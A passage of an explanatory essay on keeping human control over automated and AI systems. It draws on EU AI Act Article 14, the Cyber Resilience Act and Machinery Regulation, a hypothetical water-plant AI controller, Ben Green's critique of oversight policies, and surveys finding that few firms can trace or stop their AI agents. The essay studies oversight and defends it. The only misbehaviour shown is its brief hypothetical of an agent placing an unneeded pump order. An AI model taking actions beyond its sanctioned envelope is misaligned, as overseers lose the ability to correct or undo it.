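| Benefit fraud in Michigan | Ten days for the claimant, no urgency for the state | Employers' and claimants' explanations | A fraud finding and a penalty |
| ChatGPT account, June 2025 | Months, in hindsight | Mostly the user's conversations | No report to the police |

Michigan's claimants had more time than the missile officers but were much less able to stop a false warning. The officers could decline to launch by doing nothing. A claimant had to find a message, understand an accusation and answer it before a deadline, while the agency, which could correct the mistake, didn't have to look at it.

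At OpenAI, doing nothing meant that the police never heard about the account, so the warning was easy to decline even though some of the people who had read the conversations wanted to act on it. The right default depends on the warning. It makes sense to require a person to look at independent evidence first when responding to a false warning would do severe harm that is hard to undo, as with a fraud penalty or a missile launch. An earthquake alert should go out by default, because a late alert is useless and hiding under a table unnecessarily does no harm.

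Whether officers act on a warning also depends on how much they trust the system. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks that Soviet officers found it easier to dismiss false alarms because they knew how unreliable their equipment was. Engineers should still make warning systems more reliable, but officers will find it harder to recognise a false alarm from a system that has been right for twenty years.

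## What the rules require and what organisations report doing

Michigan's claimants got their money back only by appealing and suing, in some cases years after the software had penalised them. Several newer rules try to secure human control before a system goes into use. The last column of the table shows which of the operator's abilities each rule mainly protects.

| Rule | Applies from | Main demand | What it protects |
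|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | People can monitor, interpret, override and stop a high-risk system | All four abilities, but judging in time only weakly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Learning controllers stay within a defined task, and an outside body checks learning safety components | Seeing and stopping |
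| EU Cyber Resilience Act, updates | 11 December 2027 | Security updates install by default where suitable, but users can refuse or postpone them | Declining |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers warn authorities within 24 hours | Seeing |
| US and allied guidance on AI in industrial control | December 2025, voluntary | Staff stay responsible for safety and have a fallback | All four, as advice |
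| US change plans for medical devices | In law since December 2022, optional | The regulator approves planned changes and their tests in advance | Judging, but before the change |

### Article 14 and the people who oversee AI

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that affect safety. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists what these people must be able to do:

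- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"
- remain aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires people to approve individual actions only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A repair system at L4, which acts without a new human decision, can therefore comply as long as somebody can see what it is doing and intervene.

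The safe-state requirement is better than a plain off switch. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the switches that stopped MCAS left the stabiliser where MCAS had put it. But the list sets no time limit. An engineer who needs an hour to interpret the output correctly is little help if a pipe will burst in ten minutes, although the general requirement that oversight be effective should cover this.

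The Act also applies only to AI. Its preamble excludes software that simply follows rules written by people, although people can lose control of such software too. Article 14 would therefore not have covered the storage software in Amazon's 2011 outage or the three-dip rule in Virginia's data centres.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for standalone systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

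It is less clear how the Act will treat AI in machinery. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, reported that the provisional deal made machinery law the primary law for the sector, but CMS still lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. Both could be right if the AI requirements apply to manufacturers through machinery law.

### Products that change after they are sold

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess a safety component before sale if the component uses machine learning and its behaviour can change through learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

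A learning controller must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space. This requirement is a legal version of the action envelope. The controller must also allow data about safety decisions to be recorded, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The regulation also generally allows a stopped machine to restart only when a person deliberately operates a control. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart it. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The software that started a tenth copy of a program after counting nine would need a similar rule, but it isn't machinery.

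The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers request approval for future changes to a device at the same time as approval for the device itself. In its guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

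A plan for a heart monitor might allow retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version still catches 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings. Such a plan sets an action envelope for changes to the software. It prevents a device from gradually changing into one that nobody reviewed, but only if the tests measure the right thing. A test on recordings could have measured how well the defibrillators in the MADIT-RIT trial recognised dangerous rhythms, but not whether treating those rhythms helped patients.

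### Updates that install themselves

Security updates repair products remotely. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide for automatic security updates where suitable. The updates must be on by default, and customers must be able to postpone them or easily opt out. This gives the manufacturer L4 authority over the customer's device unless the customer opts out.

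In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act says that the automatic-update requirement does not apply to products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

However, waiting has become more dangerous. According to ZDFheute's *BSI-Lagebericht sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI*, Germany's interior minister said that the average time available to fix a known flaw before attackers used it fell from 61 days in 2024 to eight in the second quarter of 2026. Yet Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take months to patch* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity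 agency, took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

Some critical service providers may therefore have to install patches automatically, because their own organisation takes too long to approve them. But in ENISA (2026), companies and other stakeholders warned that more frequent patches may cause more disruptions. A sensible compromise is to update a few machines first and the rest a day later if those still work. This takes one of the eight days and could stop a faulty update from reaching every machine at once.

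### An early warning within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report when attackers exploit a flaw in a product and when a severe incident affects a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting Platform* (2026) sets out the steps. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

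The reports go to ENISA and national computer incident response teams. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, manufacturers must also inform affected users. For a customer whose pumps run on the manufacturer's software, this notice may be the first sign of a problem.

The reporting duty probably covers some failures of automatic repair. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker taking over the channel a manufacturer uses to send security updates. Manufacturers must also state whether they suspect a malicious act, which implies that an accident can count as a severe incident. But a bad repair that has nothing to do with security, such as switching to a disassembled pump, would not count.

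The reporting clock starts when a manufacturer becomes "aware". Under the Commission's guidance, this happens when an initial assessment, which must be immediate, gives reasonable certainty. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* describes a customer who reports at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon that strange programs are running on several devices. If the ticket stays unresolved over the weekend, a notification on Monday may be late. But the manufacturer doesn't have to staff a weekend service, and the clock doesn't start if the same report arrives outside business hours and nobody sees it.

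The 24 hours for reporting an attack start when the manufacturer learns of it, which slightly rewards companies for not monitoring. A manufacturer with round-the-clock monitoring that learns of an attack on Saturday has until Sunday to report it, while one without such monitoring may not learn of it until Monday and so have until Tuesday. The rule may still be reasonable, because a small company can't staff a control room all night, but it doesn't limit how long an attack can go unreported.

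Once a company does suspect something, it has reason to report too much. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. Suppose a needless report costs a manufacturer €5,000 in staff time, and failing to report a real attack costs it €500,000. By the repair threshold, $C/(C+L)$, it should report anything with more than about a 1% chance of being real. Mondaq likewise advises manufacturers to report when in doubt. As with the skiers' phones, the sender doesn't pay for the time recipients spend on false alarms.

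Manufacturers also face practical obstacles. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs a compliance company, says that at launch manufacturers had to file through a web form with a secure login. He advises them to check that whoever is on call can log in from home. They also need to know who still runs their old products, because the duty covers products they stopped selling years ago. Ireland's authority accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

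The day before reporting began, the German industry association Bitkom said in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared. Germany's parliament passed the accompanying national law on 15 October, five weeks after reporting started. By December, the German government thought the reporting process was working but saw problems with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

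Two German associations argue in *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* that the law's paperwork takes staff away from developing products. They want lighter duties for low-risk software that goes online only for updates. Lighter duties seem reasonable for a word processor, but much less so for a pump controller, because a bad update could change how the pump runs.

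### A water plant whose controller can change the pumps

Suppose a town's waterworks buys an AI controller in 2028. The controller monitors pressure, flow and vibration, and can change pump speeds or switch pumps without human approval.

Whether a water-supply controller counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends on its purpose. The Act covers systems intended as safety components in water supply, and its preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A controller that protects pipes from dangerous pressure would therefore probably be high-risk. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says the duties for critical infrastructure start in December 2027. If the controller is part of a regulated product, a vendor's claim that it only saves electricity may not keep it out of the high-risk category. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that AI in such products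 can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose.

If the controller is high-risk, the main duties fall as follows:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Controller's manufacturer | Build in monitoring, override and a safe stop, and keep automatic logs (AI Act) |
| Controller's manufacturer | Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents, and tell affected users (Cyber Resilience Act) |
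| Manufacturer of a learning safety component for the pumps | Have an outside body assess it, and limit it to a defined task (Machinery Regulation) |
| Waterworks | Appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, follow the instructions and keep the logs (AI Act) |
| Waterworks | Report significant incidents to the national authority, with a first warning in 24 hours (NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services) |

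Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* describes the same division of duties, in which the provider designs the means of control and the organisation appoints people to use them. If the waterworks had bought its controller before December 2027, many of the AI Act's duties would apply only after the controller's design changed significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

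Suppose a pressure sensor starts to read too low. The controller speeds up the pumps, and the real pressure rises from 4 bar by 0.1 bar a minute. The pipes are safe up to 6 bar, so the operator has 20 minutes to step in. If she first learns of the problem from a separate alarm at 5 bar, she has only 10 minutes left.

The operator needs to see that the controller has raised the pump speed, and to see a second gauge that doesn't rely on the faulty sensor. She needs the authority to overrule the controller without phoning her manager. Her manual setting has to stay in force until she releases it, or the controller will speed the pumps up again. The pumps must keep running when she stops the controller, because the town needs water and a sudden loss of pressure can draw dirty water into the pipes. Returning them to a fixed, moderate speed is safer than switching them off.

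An operator who is at home, half an hour away, cannot use a stop button on the plant wall. A remote stop button would help, but it makes the plant easier to attack. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI), quoted in dpa-AFX's *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, tells operators to keep industrial controls off the internet, or to protect them properly if they must be connected.

A limit on the controller is therefore more dependable than a fast human response. Pump pressure rises roughly with the square of speed, so if the controller may never run the pumps more than 10% above their normal speed, the pressure reaches at most

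$$4 \times 1.1^2 \approx 4.8 \text{ bar}$$

and the pipes survive even if nobody wakes up. A limit of 10% an hour would not be enough. After three increases the pressure would be $4 \times 1.1^6 \approx 7.1$ bar. Article 14 leaves this choice to the provider and the waterworks, although the choice matters more here than the stop button.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from several allied countries, published more practical guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise plants to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify the risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also warn that staff may lose manual skills and advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. Plants don't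 have to follow this advice, and water companies may find it hard to afford. *ENISA NIS360 2026* (Paganini, 2026) lists water among the sectors that remain in ENISA's "risk zone" despite general improvement.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

All of this depends on operators being able to do what the rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee software used by governments. Some banned fully automatic decisions, some protected officials' discretion to overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Based on research into how people use such software, Green concluded that they generally can't perform the oversight these policies require.

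He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an official's signature makes a faulty system look acceptable, and when the system goes wrong, people blame the official instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it. The Michigan case supports part of his argument, since the agency there later reversed many fraud findings even where staff had been involved.

Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using software for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence.

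Several later writers accept much of his evidence but want to improve human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes institutions that assume overseers will make mistakes and have others check their work. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an effective overseer needs enough power over the outcome, enough information, self-control and the right intentions. A tired engineer with one faulty gauge would not meet these conditions.

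The EU's law only partly meets this standard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how unevenly it divides responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Providers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the organisations using the systems decide how many alarms each person handles and whether rejecting a repair takes longer than approving it. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, because people can know about a bias and still be affected by it.

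Others are more sceptical of human oversight. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people treat it as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, claims there is no evidence that it works. That claim is too strong. The missile officers of 1980 correctly rejected a false attack warning within minutes because they could compare it with direct sensor data.

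Green wrote about government decisions, many of which concern people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. An official often cannot check such a prediction at the time. If a water plant has a second gauge, an engineer can check the first against it, so Green's objection is weaker there. But she could still fail, because she sees far fewer faults than the official sees cases and may have only minutes to react.

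His burden of proof would work well in plants, because a waterworks can run drills. If operators caught a simulated sensor fault in all of 20 unannounced drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take about 60 drills without a failure, or more than a year of weekly tests. A manufacturer could pool results from many plants, if their control rooms are similar enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the same difficulty. A checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can pass it, while realistic tests take far more resources and have to fit each workplace.

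### What organisations say about their own control

In October 2026, the analyst firm theCUBE Research released a study of how companies govern AI agents and prepare for incidents. The firm surveyed 25 technology and security leaders for the AI Cybersecurity and Resilience Summit. SiliconANGLE Media, whose livestreaming studio broadcast the summit, also published the account of the results, *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026).

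Nineteen of the 25 organisations had agents in production, and none let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI or an agent, and 11 admitted that they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across their systems.

Only six respondents had no agents in production, so at least five of the 11 with gaps had them. These respondents said that no agent takes high-risk actions without a person, yet they couldn't fully trace what their agents had done. Their answer may therefore describe company policy better than the agents' behaviour. At least 15 of the 19 respondents with agents in production had never tested an incident.

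The percentages are very rough because there were only 25 respondents. Four out of 25 is 16%, but even if theCUBE Research had chosen the respondents at random, the share among all such companies could be from about 5% to 36%. People who take part in a study on AI resilience may also care about the subject more than most.

Faye points out that restoring an agent to an earlier version doesn't undo the changes it has already made to records and transactions, so recovery takes more than a rollback. If an agent orders 40 unnecessary pumps, restoring yesterday's version leaves the order in place, and someone has to find and cancel it before the supplier ships.

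According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency*, research by Rubrik Zero Labs found that 88% of security leaders wanted a way to undo an agent's actions and that confidence in existing tools was low. Rubrik sells backup and recovery software, so it benefits from that finding, and almost anyone would say they wanted such a feature if the question didn't mention a price.

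People also tend to rate their own organisations generously. In an earlier study by theCUBE Research, described in SiliconANGLE (2026), most organisations rated themselves as strong against a respected US security framework, but only 12% said they could recover all their data after an attack, and 34% had lost more than 30% of their data in the past year. In Germany, 90% of surveyed firms rated their IT security as good or very good, according to dpa-AFX, while the head of the BSI says that many organisations overestimate theirs.

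Surveys of this kind cannot show whether human approval prevents bad repairs. When a manager answers "yes, a person approves high-risk actions", that person might check each action against independent data or approve many requests quickly without checking them, and the manager may not know which. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as high-risk, so two could give the same answer even if only one lets its agents restart databases without approval.

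Testing a kill switch can reveal limits that managers don't know about. According to the Cloud Security Alliance article, several heads of security tested theirs and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately, so staff had to isolate them step by step. Before the test, any of these companies could truthfully have reported in a survey that it had a kill switch.
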